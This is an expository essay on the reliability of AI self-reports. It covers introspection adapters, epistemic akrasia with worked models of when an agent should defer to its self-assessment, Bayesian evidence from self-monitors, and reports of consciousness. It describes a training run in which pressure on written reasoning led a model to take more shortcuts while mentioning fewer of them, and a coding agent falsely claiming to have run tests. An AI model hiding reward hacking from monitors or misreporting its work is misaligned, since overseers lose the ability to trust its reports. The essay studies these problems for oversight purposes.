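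Shenoy and colleagues, Atkinson and colleagues, and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* did not test whether contrary information in the context overrides an adapter's report. The closest result comes from a side experiment in which Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter to answer whether a model had a particular behaviour. Its answers were right more than 90% of the time, so asking about a behaviour the model did not have usually did not make the model claim it. But the questions gave no evidence that the model had the behaviour, and the adapter had been trained on questions of this kind.

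A direct test could use two copies of a model, one that adds errors when asked to fix spelling and one that does not, with the same adapter attached to both. Before asking about unusual behaviour, the experimenter would show each copy one of three documents of equal length: an audit of 500 of its past corrections that found many added errors, an audit that found none, or an unrelated text. The possible results would point to different explanations:

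| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Each copy gives the same report whatever it reads | The reporter does not use the audit, or the model does not believe it |
| Both copies report what the audit found | Information in the context overrides the signal from the weights |
| The audit shifts the reports, but the copies still differ | The reporter combines the two sources |
| After the clean audit, both copies report fewer behaviours of every kind | The audit has made the model generally more cautious |

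The audit might also change the behaviour, so the experimenter would need to have each copy correct some spelling with the audit still in its context. To check whether the copy believed the audit, the experimenter could let it choose between doing a proofreading job and passing the job to another model. The logit lens could help show where the audit took effect. If the middle layers still favoured words about added errors but the copy's answer denied the errors, the audit had probably changed only the answer.

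Contradicting the coding agent's report that "I sometimes claim to have run tests when I haven't" would take a record of many sessions, because a single session in which the agent did run the tests is compatible with that report.

### Training pressure on reports

Training can also change what a model reports about itself without giving it any new information about itself, as when a model is trained to deny having inner states. Two of the AuditBench models had an implanted behaviour but, when asked directly, admitted it only after Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter.

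*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about how a model's reports of its own shortcuts changed when training put direct pressure on its written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, also known as reward hacking, means scoring well without properly doing the task. When a model writes in its reasoning that it is taking a shortcut, that sentence is a self-monitoring report.

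Over the run, the frequency of terms related to shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose in the same proportion, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 11 were unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 were unmentioned.

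The target state changed, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the pressure on the reports. But shortcuts apparently became more common, so the drop in mentions cannot be explained by fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% figure also counts words rather than shortcuts, so it would also fall if the model began to describe its shortcuts in other terms.

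The pressure changed what the model wrote, but the figures don't show whether the model still represented its shortcuts internally. A probe trained to detect shortcuts from the activations could help answer this, provided it worked equally well on shortcuts the model didn't mention and those it discussed openly.

The coding agent could learn the same lesson if it were penalised for writing "I did not run the tests". It could avoid the penalty by running the tests or by leaving the sentence out, and the programmer would need the command log to tell which it had done.

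## Which should give way when a self-assessment and a belief conflict

When the report "I ran the tests" contradicts the command log, the report should normally give way, because a log is a better record of commands than a monitor of unknown quality. The choice is harder when the report is about one of the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the agent traces the date-parsing function line by line and concludes, by sound reasoning, that its repair is correct. A reviewing program with an excellent record finds no particular error but warns that repairs like this one have usually been wrong. The agent accepts the warning and reports "my belief that the repair is correct is not justified", but continues to rely on the belief.

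This report is a *self-assessment*, a self-monitoring report about whether one of the agent's conclusions is justified. The agent believes something while also believing that it isn't justified in doing so, a condition philosophers call *epistemic akrasia*.

### Evidence about one's own reasoning

The agent has two kinds of evidence. The code is *first-order evidence*, which bears directly on whether the repair is correct. The warning is *higher-order evidence*, which bears on whether the agent reasoned well, and so only indirectly on the repair.

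The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who concludes from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and this evidence strongly supports her conclusion. She then notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, which impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time. Her altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank, but it would still be reckless to head out over the Pacific.

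Higher-order evidence differs from ordinary evidence that a source is misleading. Someone who learns that a red light is shining on a wall stops trusting the wall's red appearance, but can still see that the appearance made it reasonable to believe the wall was red. Aisha, however, has to doubt whether her gauges ever supported her conclusion. Her doubt is also specific to her, since her altitude gives a colleague who checks the same figures on the ground no reason to doubt their own conclusion.

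### Three positions on the conflict

The agent could obey a rule against akrasia by giving up either its belief about the repair or its judgement that the belief is unjustified, so the rule does not determine which attitude should change.

Many philosophers think that the belief should give way, at least in ordinary cases. Christensen's *Epistemic Akrasia* describes Anya, a medical resident who calculates a drug dosage, then learns that she has been awake for 30 hours and knows she has a long history of miscalculating when tired. She should lose confidence in the dosage even if the patient's chart supports it. Adam Elga's rule for disagreements suggests how much confidence to lose. A person's confidence in being right should equal the probability that, before thinking the problem through, they would have given to being right in such circumstances. For Aisha, that is 50%. If nine in ten of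 the reviewer's warnings are accurate, the coding agent should be only 10% confident that its reasoning was sound.

The problem with this position is that it requires people to set aside good evidence. If Aisha's readings logically guarantee that she has enough fuel, they still do after she notices her altitude, so she would have to doubt something her evidence guarantees. The position can also undermine itself, because someone who holds it and finds that equally competent philosophers reject it would have to become less confident in it.

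Michael Titelbaum argues that the self-assessment should give way. He holds that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires of them, so if the code supports the coding agent's conclusion, the agent is irrational to judge "my belief is not justified". Christensen replies that even a perfect reasoner can receive misleading evidence that its reasoning is faulty, because whether its thinking is working properly is a matter of fact that pure reasoning cannot settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Titelbaum's position looks dogmatic, since it would have Aisha set off fully confident with a plane full of passengers.

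A third group, which includes Brian Weatherson, thinks the agent may hold both beliefs, since the code supports one and the warning supports the other. Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, argues that this follows from two plausible claims: that people should proportion their beliefs to their evidence, and that evidence can be misleading about what it supports. Daniel Greco's *A puzzle about epistemic akrasia* (2014) points out a problem with denying it. If akrasia were always irrational, nobody could have a justified false belief about what they ought to believe, although justified false beliefs seem possible on every other subject.

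Christensen thinks akrasia is sometimes rational. In his example, professors have persuaded a student, Chitra, that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational, though they grant that beliefs based on past experience are usually accurate. She is confident that her sandwich will nourish her, because all her earlier ones did, and also confident that this belief is irrational. Both attitudes seem reasonable given what she has been taught. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The rationality of epistemic akrasia*, also present several families of counterexamples to the claim that akrasia is always irrational.

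Chitra has no reason to think an irrational belief about bread is likely to be false, but Anya's tiredness makes her calculation likely to be wrong as well as badly reasoned. The coding agent is like Anya, because the reviewer's warning suggests that the repair may not work. Christensen's exception therefore does not cover the agent, and on his view the agent should lose confidence.

### The bootstrapping objection

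Sophie Horowitz has developed the main objection to letting both attitudes stand, which is that it seems to permit an absurd kind of reasoning that philosophers call *bootstrapping*. The coding agent believes that the repair is correct and that the warning suggested otherwise, so it could conclude that the warning was misleading. After doing this for a hundred repairs, it could credit itself with a perfect record and dismiss the reviewer as worthless without having run a single test.

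Agolli replies that bootstrapping is objectionable because it uses a method's own disputed results to vindicate the method. An agent could avoid this circularity by checking the conclusions it kept against the facts, such as whether those repairs later passed their tests, to learn how often it is right when it resists warnings. This is a way for an agent to become justified in resisting a warning, but it does not fully answer Horowitz. Someone who thinks both beliefs are rational still has to explain why the agent may not draw the obvious conclusion from them in a single case.

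### The case for always deferring

Agolli considers a rule for AI agents that sides with the self-assessment: when it judges a belief unjustified, the agent should give up the belief. The best argument for the rule treats it as a policy and does not depend on which of the three positions is right:

1. An agent cannot tell, case by case, which of the warnings it accepts are misleading.
2. It can therefore only keep its conclusions whatever the warnings are, or give them up whenever it accepts a warning.
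3. The warnings are usually accurate.
4. Giving up the conclusions therefore does better overall, even though the agent will lose some good ones.

Lasonen-Aarnio similarly argues that a person's akratic belief can fit the evidence perfectly and still reveal a bad disposition. A lifeguard who sees a realistic illusion of someone drowning, believes it, and stays in her chair has no genuine reason to jump in, because nobody is drowning. But she would also stay in her chair if someone were. People cannot be disposed to ignore their evidence only when it is misleading, because they would need a way to track the truth without relying on evidence.

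Agolli calls the corresponding assumption about AI agents *No Discrimination*. It means that no agent can tell accurate warnings from misleading ones well enough to do better than always deferring. An agent could make the policy argument fail without telling them apart perfectly.

Christensen had already argued that dispositions can be more selective than Lasonen-Aarnio allows. Chitra ignores the supposed irrationality of her belief about the sandwich, but if she went to medical school and miscalculated a dosage while short of sleep, she would still take a warning about her reasoning seriously. Her selectivity comes from her beliefs about rationality, while that of Agolli's agent comes from information that its self-assessment cannot use.

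This agent is *dissociated*. The process that determines which conclusions it keeps uses an internal signal of whether its reasoning was sound, meaning that the reasoning responded competently to its starting information. The self-assessment has no access to this signal, or to any record of how well the agent's decisions to keep conclusions have turned out. In the coding agent, the signal might be a state that usually occurs when the agent has traced every branch of a function correctly. The agent keeps its belief because the signal is strong. Its self-assessment rejects the belief because the only evidence available to it is the reviewer's record.

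### A thousand warned conclusions

Agolli shows with an example that a dissociated agent can do better than one that defers. An agent reaches 1,000 conclusions and receives a warning about each. In 900 cases the warning is accurate and the conclusion is *ill-founded*, meaning the reasoning behind it was defective. In the other 100 the conclusion is *well-founded* and the warning is misleading. The agent gains one point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses one for keeping an ill-founded one, and scores zero for giving up a conclusion.

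The signal is present in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones, which makes 95 and 45 cases. Three policies then give these results:

| Policy | Well-founded conclusions kept | Ill-founded conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a conclusion only if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |

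Without the signal, the agent could choose only between 0 and −800, and the argument for deferring would be right by a wide margin. The signal makes No Discrimination false, since about 68% of the conclusions the agent keeps are well-founded, compared with 10% of all the conclusions that triggered a warning.

More generally, let π be the share of warned conclusions that are well-founded, *v* the gain from keeping one of those, and *w* the loss from keeping an ill-founded one. Following the signal beats deferring if

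P(signal | well-founded) / P(signal | ill-founded) > (1 − π)*w* / (π*v*).

In the example, the right-hand side is 9, and the signal is 19 times as likely in well-founded cases as in ill-founded ones. The result depends on the scoring. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion lost three points instead of one, the signal would have to be 27 times as likely. Following it would score 95 − 135 = −40, so the agent would do better to defer.

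### A self-assessment that is usually right

So far the self-assessment has rejected all 1,000 conclusions, so a critic could call it crude. Agolli therefore gives it its own cue, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed step in the reasoning. The self-assessment then approves any conclusion that is more likely than not to be well-founded, given that cue.

| Signal | Cue | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Agent | Self-assessment |
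|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, correctly approving 40 conclusions and rejecting 880. But a rule that let it overrule the agent would make a difference only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those, so the rule would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

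The reason is that the cases where the self-assessment and the agent disagree are not typical. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, which is mostly when its reasoning was sound. So when the self-assessment rejects a conclusion that the agent keeps, the rejection is much more likely to be a mistake than rejections in general. A developer who found the self-assessment 92% accurate over all 1,000 cases would have learned very little about whether it should overrule the agent.

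The margin is narrow, however, because the 101 disputed conclusions are worth only 57 − 44 = 13 points. If each ill-founded conclusion subtracted 1.5 points, the disputed conclusions would be worth −9 points, and always deferring to the self-assessment would raise the score from 27.5 to 36.5. A false belief about a repair could easily harm a programmer more than a true one helps. So the example shows that a good overall record is not enough to justify overruling the agent, but it does not show that overruling the agent is usually a mistake.

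The agent can also act on the self-assessment without giving up the belief. Suppose the agent reports each conclusion it keeps, gaining one point if the conclusion is well-founded and losing one if it is not. It can first check a conclusion, which takes 0.2 points off its score but reveals whether the conclusion is well-founded and prevents an ill-founded report. Checking the 39 conclusions that the self-assessment approved would lower their total score from 37 to 30.2. Checking the 101 that it rejected would raise their total from 13 to 36.8. The agent therefore does best if it keeps all 140 conclusions and checks only the rejected ones. Similarly, the coding agent could keep working on the assumption that its repair is correct, but run the tests before releasing it.

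### Why the conflict does not show which side is wrong

Another agent could have the same conflict and need the opposite remedy. Agolli imagines an auditing agent that finds two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger are not unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. The agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent still believes it. This agent should give up its belief, whereas the dissociated agent's self-assessment needs better information.

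Agolli makes the point exact with two populations of 1,000 warned cases. Each contains 100 well-founded conclusions. In both, the agent keeps 140 conclusions and the self-assessment rejects everything. The populations differ only in how many of the 140 are well-founded:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded conclusions among the 140 kept | 95 | 45 |
| Score for keeping conclusions | +50 | −50 |
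| Score if rejected conclusions must go | 0 | 0 |
| Correct self-assessments | 900 | 900 |
| Correct self-assessments if they copy the agent's decisions | 950 | 850 |

A rule based only on the warnings' accuracy and whether the agent and its self-assessment agree will treat the two populations identically, so whatever it does will improve one and damage the other.

This counts against three ways of removing the conflict. A *veto* withdraws any conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. It would correct the auditing agent but make the dissociated agent discard 57 well-founded conclusions. An *echo* makes the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps. It would make the dissociated agent's self-assessments more accurate, but only because that agent's decisions happen to follow a good signal. It would also make the auditing agent's correct self-assessment wrong. The third way is to reward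 the agent during training whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree. The agent could earn this reward by learning either the veto or the echo, so a higher reward would not show that its reasoning had improved.

Experiments have found both kinds of damage in related settings. Agolli cites work in which language models reviewed their own answers without outside feedback and changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. In another experiment, models were rewarded according to the grades they gave their own work, and those grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy. No model in these experiments was trained to make its beliefs and self-assessments agree, so the results illustrate the risk but don't show how large it is.

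Counting conflicts is also a poor way to track progress. If the auditing agent had at first approved its conclusion about the invoice and later learned to detect the bad inference, it would have become more akratic because its self-assessment had improved.

### What Comparative Authority requires

Agolli's principle of *Comparative Authority* applies when an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. The rejection is a reason to examine the conclusion, but it does not automatically justify withdrawing it. Developers should require the agent to withdraw such conclusions only if they have evidence that this makes it better at separating sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The self-assessment must also be open to correction by reliable information that already guides the agent's decisions about which conclusions to keep, without simply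 copying those decisions.

When a self-assessment and a belief conflict, the system should check the disputed reasoning with a different method from the one that produced it. For example, the coding agent could run its function on dates at the ends of months instead of rereading the same lines. The results would determine which one to revise.

The self-assessment also needs the information it lacks, which developers could supply as either the signal itself or a record of how often the agent's decisions to keep conclusions have been right. With the signal, the dissociated agent's self-assessment would approve all 140 conclusions, because even the 101 disputed ones are well-founded slightly more often than not. The conflict would disappear, and the agent would keep the same conclusions as before.

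A self-assessment that simply echoed the agent would also remove the conflict, but it might no longer distinguish the 39 conclusions that are nearly all well-founded from the 101 that are worth checking. If the agent then reported everything unchecked, its beliefs and reports would together score 100, compared with 123.8 if it checked the disputed conclusions. To avoid this, the self-assessment should treat the signal as one input among several, weight it by its measured reliability, and keep its own checks that can contradict the agent.

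An encapsulated self-assessment could not meet this requirement, because it could not use the signal. A self-assessment that changed whenever the agent's beliefs changed would not meet it either. Likewise, if the monitor that reports on test runs always repeated the agent's current beliefs about the tests, it could never expose a mistake in them.

Deferring to the self-assessment is safe in one special case, which Agolli calls *screening*, where the signal adds no information about soundness beyond what the self-assessment already provides. Deferring then never discards a conclusion that was worth keeping on all the evidence, whatever the losses from mistakes. Without screening, deferring will discard such a conclusion for some combination of gains and losses.

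### What the argument leaves unproved

The calculations are correct, but Agolli chose the numbers to show that such an agent is possible, not to estimate values for any real system. No study has yet measured a signal of soundness, so none has shown that such a signal keeps guiding a model's decisions after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to the model's self-assessment.

It is also unclear whether the two sides of the conflict are beliefs. A language model might write "the repair is correct" in response to one prompt and "my analysis does not justify that" in response to another, without believing either. Agolli grants that such a model would not be akratic, but argues that its developers would still have to decide which output should prevail, and that they could not do so from the disagreement alone.

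Developers can't tell whether a veto would help until they know which disputed conclusions were well-founded. Until they have checked enough of them, they need a default. Comparative Authority puts the burden of proof on the veto. Where mistakes would be serious, a developer could reasonably reverse this and require evidence that the agent is good at resisting warnings before allowing it to resist them. The policy argument supports this reversed default, because keeping every conclusion it was warned about is disastrous for an agent whose signal turns out to be worthless.

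### How to test it

Agolli proposes varying the signal and the reviewer's record separately, which would test for a *double dissociation*, a pattern that neuropsychologists use as evidence that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. If a coding agent's belief about the repair and its self-assessment depend on separate mechanisms, changing the signal should affect only whether the agent keeps the belief, and changing the reviewer's record while the signal stays strong should affect only the self-assessment.

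If strengthening the signal also changed the self-assessment, the self-assessment would already have access to the signal. If giving the reviewer a better record made the agent drop the belief despite a strong signal, the agent would be at least partly deferring to the warning.

A double dissociation would not show that the signal is worth following. To test that, an experimenter would need cases where the soundness of the agent's reasoning is known and doesn't always match the truth of its conclusion, such as repairs that work although the agent misread the code, and repairs that fail because the agent reasoned well from a misleading manual. The experimenter would also have to vary the accuracy of the warnings, the reviewer's record and how assertively the reviewer states each warning independently of one another. Otherwise the agent might appear to recognise misleading warnings when it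 was only responding to their tone.

The experimenter should also measure the signal among the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, not among all those that drew a warning. In Agolli's example, the self-assessment rejects 60 well-founded conclusions and 880 ill-founded ones, so the signal is worth following only if it is more than 14.7 times as likely in well-founded cases as in ill-founded ones. Over all 1,000 cases, the threshold would be 9 times. The signal in the example is 19 times as likely, so it still passes. A signal that was 12 times as likely would look useful over all 1,000 cases but would not justify resisting the self-assessment.

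A further experiment would compare a veto, training for agreement, and a self-assessment that receives the signal but keeps its own checks. It would test each on the same new problems, alongside a matched agent with no incentive to agree with itself. Agolli predicts that the veto will make the agent abandon more of its well-founded conclusions after misleading warnings, and that giving the self-assessment the signal will reduce conflict without making decisions less accurate. The effect of training for agreement should depend on whether it changes the agent's decisions or its self-assessments.

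### Whether an encapsulated failure is irrational

It may seem unfair to call a self-assessment irrational for ignoring the signal if it has no access to that signal. People are normally irrational if they ignore relevant reasons they possess, and Jenkin (2025) asks in *Encapsulated Failures* whether encapsulation, this lack of access, excuses them.

One answer, *Lenience*, is that inability is a complete excuse, because nobody can be required to do what they cannot do. Jenkin rejects this because of cases like one the philosopher David Lewis reported about himself. He believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs probably survived because he used them in different situations and never brought them together, but holding all three still seems clearly irrational.

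The opposite answer, *Austerity*, is that encapsulation is no excuse. This seems too harsh on someone who looks at a pencil in a glass of water and automatically forms a fleeting belief that it is bent, despite knowing about refraction. It also misses a difference between two employees who both receive praise and pay rises. One believes she is doing well but cannot stop feeling anxious, while the other feels confident but persistently believes he is about to lose his job. Jenkin thinks the second employee's belief is more irrational than the first one's anxiety, because emotions are more encapsulated than ordinary beliefs.

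Jenkin's own view, *Architectural Sensitivity*, is that the requirement to respond to reasons still applies, but the more encapsulated the system that produced a belief, the less irrational the belief is when it fails to respond. Lewis's beliefs are highly irrational because he could correct them as soon as he considered them together, while the belief about the pencil is only very weakly irrational.

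The period of time also matters. Years of practice can teach a chess player's visual system to pick out available moves at a glance. An amateur who has known the rules for just as long but still fails to see that castling is possible is more at fault than someone fooled by the pencil. Jenkin answers the objection that people cannot be required to do the impossible by arguing that most encapsulated systems can eventually respond to reasons, through training or indirect methods such as therapy.

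The view is not just a claim about how much control people have, which is separate from encapsulation. The argument's main weakness is that it relies on intuitions about cases. Jenkin accepts that these intuitions could be mistaken and that Lenience or Austerity could be correct.

By this standard, the coding agent's log is a reason it possesses, because it can use the log to decide whether to release the repair. If its monitor is strongly encapsulated and still reports "I ran the tests", the failure to correct that report within one session is only slightly irrational. If the monitor is perfectly encapsulated, the failure is not irrational, though the report is just as false. The standard for longer periods is harder to apply. A chess player learns by playing, but if the agent's weights stay fixed between sessions, only its developers can retrain the monitor, so a failure that persists for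 months may be more their fault than the agent's.

The same reasoning supports giving a dissociated agent's self-assessment better information. Agolli leaves open whether the signal is part of the agent's evidence, but thinks there is a good case that it is if it comes from a learned check of particular steps in the reasoning. Jenkin holds that an agent possesses a reason if it can use that reason to guide inferences or actions, and this signal already guides which conclusions the agent keeps. If the signal is a reason, the self-assessment is the side that fails to respond to it, and lack of access only partly excuses that failure.

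## How correction by other beliefs affects the value of a self-report as evidence

A programmer can decide how far to trust the agent's report without settling whether the monitor is rational. The decision depends on how often the monitor is wrong and whether its report adds anything to what the programmer already knows. An encapsulated monitor keeps making the same errors whatever the agent learns, but its evidence is separate from the agent's beliefs. If those beliefs can correct the monitor, it may be right more often, but its report may only repeat what the agent already believed.

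### What one report is worth

Suppose the programmer has lost the command log and wants to know whether the agent skipped the tests. An encapsulated monitor reports "I skipped the tests" in 80% of the sessions in which the agent skipped them (its *hit rate*) and in 10% of the sessions in which it did not (its *false-alarm rate*). The report is therefore eight times as probable when it is true as when it is false. This number is its *likelihood ratio*, and Bayes' rule uses it to update the odds:

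odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

If the agent skips the tests in a fifth of such sessions, the programmer starts with a probability of 0.2 that the tests were skipped, or odds of 0.25. The report raises the odds to 2, which is a probability of 0.67. The agent makes no report in 20% of sessions with skipped tests and 90% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 0.22, so the absence of a report lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.05.

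Hearing the report twice does not justify multiplying by eight twice, because a monitor that is wrong about a session will probably give the same wrong answer when the programmer asks again. A second source, such as a colleague's recollection, provides its full value as evidence only if its errors tend to have different causes. Encapsulation makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. If the monitor and the agent's beliefs came from the same faulty training data, they could share errors even though neither could affect the other during a session.

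### When a belief hides the signal

Now suppose the agent can correct its monitor. It treats the monitor's output as a signal, combines it with its other beliefs, and reports only what it then finds more likely than not. It has learned in training that it skips the tests in 1% of sessions. Even when the monitor signals a skipped test, the agent's probability that it skipped the tests rises only from 0.01 to 0.07, so it never reports a skipped test. Because the agent is silent in every session, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the programmer's probability that it skipped the tests stays at 0.2.

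The same policy looks much better if the agent's belief is true. Suppose it skips the tests in 2% of sessions and knows this. In 1,000 sessions, the signal occurs in 16 of the 20 with skipped tests and in 98 of the other 980. The signal is therefore false in 86% of the sessions where it occurs, and the agent is right to discount it.

| Situation (1,000 sessions) | Monitor | Skips reported | False reports | Skips missed | Sessions judged correctly |
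|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% skipped, agent believes 1% | Encapsulated | 160 | 80 | 40 | 880 |
| 20% skipped, agent believes 1% | Correctable | 0 | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| 2% skipped, agent believes 2% | Encapsulated | 16 | 98 | 4 | 898 |
| 2% skipped, agent believes 2% | Correctable | 0 | 0 | 20 | 980 |

With a true belief, correction raises accuracy from 89.8% to 98%. But a program with no monitor could match this by never reporting a skipped test. If the programmer has time to check some sessions, the uncorrected signal is more useful. Checking the 114 sessions in which it occurs would find 16 of the 20 that had skipped tests, whereas the corrected reports give no reason to check one session before another.

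In this example, the agent's belief either has no effect on the report or removes all the information from it. The report follows the signal exactly if the agent's starting probability is between 0.11 and 0.82. Below 0.11 the agent never reports a skipped test, and above 0.82 it always does.

Most real signals vary in strength, so a belief can have a more gradual effect by moving the threshold for a report. In the earlier signal detection example, the monitor reported a test run when its response exceeded 0.75, and the report's likelihood ratio was 3.4. If the agent came to believe that it nearly always runs the tests, the threshold might fall to 0. The monitor would then report 93% of real test runs, but it would also report a run in 50% of sessions without one, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.9. A programmer who saw only the sentence "I ran the tests" could not tell which threshold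 the monitor had used.

Forensic science has the same problem. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, shows that small shifts in an examiner's threshold for reporting a match can greatly change its value as evidence. Information irrelevant to the comparison could plausibly lower the threshold, and a small reduction can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

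The agent could preserve the signal by stating a probability. Starting from its taught belief of 1%, it would report 7.5% when the signal was present and 0.2% when it was absent. Both numbers are too low if the true rate is 20%, but the difference between them still carries the monitor's information. An agent that rounded both to "very unlikely" would lose that information.

### Counting the same belief twice

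A stated probability can mislead in another way. Suppose the agent and the programmer have both read an audit which found that the agent skips the tests in 80% of sessions on this project, so each starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the agent skipped them this time. The monitor's signal multiplies the agent's odds by 8, to 32 to 1, so the agent correctly reports a probability of 32/33, or 0.970.

The programmer could adopt this figure. But if the programmer treats it as new evidence and multiplies the agent's odds of 32 by the programmer's own odds of 4, the result is 128, a probability of 0.992. This counts the audit twice and lowers the estimated chance that the tests did run from 1 in 33 to 1 in 129 without any new evidence. To avoid this, the programmer can divide the agent's final odds by its starting odds to recover the likelihood ratio of 8, but only if the agent discloses its starting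 odds.

Jurors can count the same evidence twice when it has influenced an expert's findings. The Open University's *CSI*, an article on bias in forensic work, describes an examiner who uses a suspect's confession to help interpret a sample. Jurors may then treat the confession and the forensic result as independent support for each other, and overestimate the probability of guilt.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports that some forensic scientists defend the use of such context because they think it makes their decisions more accurate. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, warns that a "criminalist's paradox" can mislead analysts into relying on case facts when they should not. The sessions with a 2% rate suggest how both sides could be partly right. An examiner who uses the confession might reach the right conclusion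 more often, but a jury that has already heard the confession needs to know what the sample adds to it.

A corrected report adds evidence when it draws on information the recipient lacks. If the agent has read the log and the programmer has not, "I skipped the tests" passes on what the log shows and may be far better evidence than the monitor's signal. The same report can be worthless to someone who has already read the log. If the programmer later finds the log, she should count it and the report as roughly one piece of evidence.

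### The circularity argument

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about perception. In an example from *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (Siegel, 2011), Jill believes that Jack is angry with her. The belief makes his face look angry to her, and she takes his expression as further support for the belief. Siegel compares this to a gossip circle in which Jill tells Jack a rumour, and Jack forgets who told him and repeats it to her. She has gained little or no new reason to believe it.

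Siegel argues against *dogmatism*, the view that experiencing something is enough to justify believing it, unless there is a reason for doubt. Jill doesn't know that her belief has influenced what she sees, so she has no such reason. Dogmatism therefore implies that looking at Jack gives her more justification for her belief. Siegel finds this implausible, because perception is supposed to let people check their beliefs against the world, and Jill has only checked her belief against itself.

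An agent could reason as Jill does. Suppose it believes that it always runs the tests, and this belief makes its monitor report "I ran the tests". Citing that report as confirmation of the belief would be a kind of bootstrapping.

A perception may still support a belief that helped to produce it. Siegel accepts that expertise can improve perception, as when a radiologist sees a tumour that an untrained viewer would miss. In *Inferentialism and Cognitive Penetration of Perception*, Lyons goes further and argues that the influence of belief is harmful only when it makes perception less reliable. In one of Lyons's examples, a hiker believes for no good reason that the woods are full of snakes. The belief primes the hiker's visual system to see through the snakes' camouflage, so they spot more real snakes without any more false alarms. The hiker seems justified in believing what they see, even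 though a groundless belief helped them see it.

The two cases differ in their likelihood ratios. If Jack's face would look angry to Jill whatever his expression, the look has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence. If the hiker's belief raises the hit rate from 80% to 95% while false alarms stay at 10%, the ratio rises from 8 to 9.5. Each sighting is good evidence of a snake, and even supports the belief that the woods contain many snakes.

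The coding agent could have beliefs of either kind. Knowing that a project runs its tests under an unusual command name could help the monitor recognise test runs that it would otherwise miss. A belief about how often the agent skips the tests changes the conclusion without improving the signal, because it provides no information about this session specifically.

Lyons's standard needs care when the report is for somebody else. Lyons describes the harm both as a loss of reliability and as being cut off from the world. These usually occur together, but an agent that skips the tests in 2% of sessions and always reports running them shows only the second. Its reports are more accurate than the raw signal but completely insensitive to whether it ran the tests. Lyons asks whether the perceiver's own belief is justified, and the agent may well be justified in believing that it ran them. The programmer,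 however, wants evidence about this session, for which sensitivity matters more than overall reliability.

Predictive processing holds that the brain constantly uses what it has learned to predict its input. If so, all perception may depend on earlier beliefs. Ghijsen (2018), in *Predictive processing and foundationalism about perception*, presents this as a challenge to the view that perceptual beliefs are independent of other beliefs. But a self-monitor need not meet a stricter standard than human vision. The programmer only needs the report to be independent of the evidence they are about to combine it with.

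### Reports of feelings and the influence of training text

Contamination by prior belief is hardest to remove when a language model reports that it is conscious or in pain. Its training text contains many descriptions of human feelings and many claims about whether machines can have feelings. Developers may then train it to give a particular answer. The report may therefore reflect the model's training and nothing about its state.

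Šekrst found that such reports change easily with the prompt. A small OLMo 2 model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a direct question. When instructed to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25 answers. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries. The wording of its denials came mostly from fine-tuning.

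A learned vocabulary does not by itself make a report worthless, since people also learn from others how to talk about feelings. Šekrst trusts human reports more because they vary with people's states, for example with the strength of a stimulus. Before counting a model's report as evidence about an internal state, Šekrst would want the report to stay the same when only the framing of the question changes. If training installed the wording, an experimenter would also have to identify the state independently and show that changing the state while keeping the prompt fixed changes the report.

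DeTure's *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) uses trained denial to question whether a model whose reports about its preferences are untrustworthy can be trusted to report on its intentions, capabilities or safety. The worry is reasonable, but unreliability in one kind of report does not establish unreliability in the others. A monitor for skipped tests has its own hit rate and false-alarm rate, which developers can measure whatever the model says about consciousness. Trained denial gives developers a reason to measure these rates, but they cannot infer the rates from it.

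Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, propose a way to obtain cleaner reports. Developers would first train a model to answer questions about itself that have known answers, such as whether it can do a certain task or which part of a text most influenced its answer. They would limit the model's opportunities to infer the answers from outside information or its own output. Perez and Long hope the model would learn to consult its internal states and keep doing so when asked whether it feels pain.

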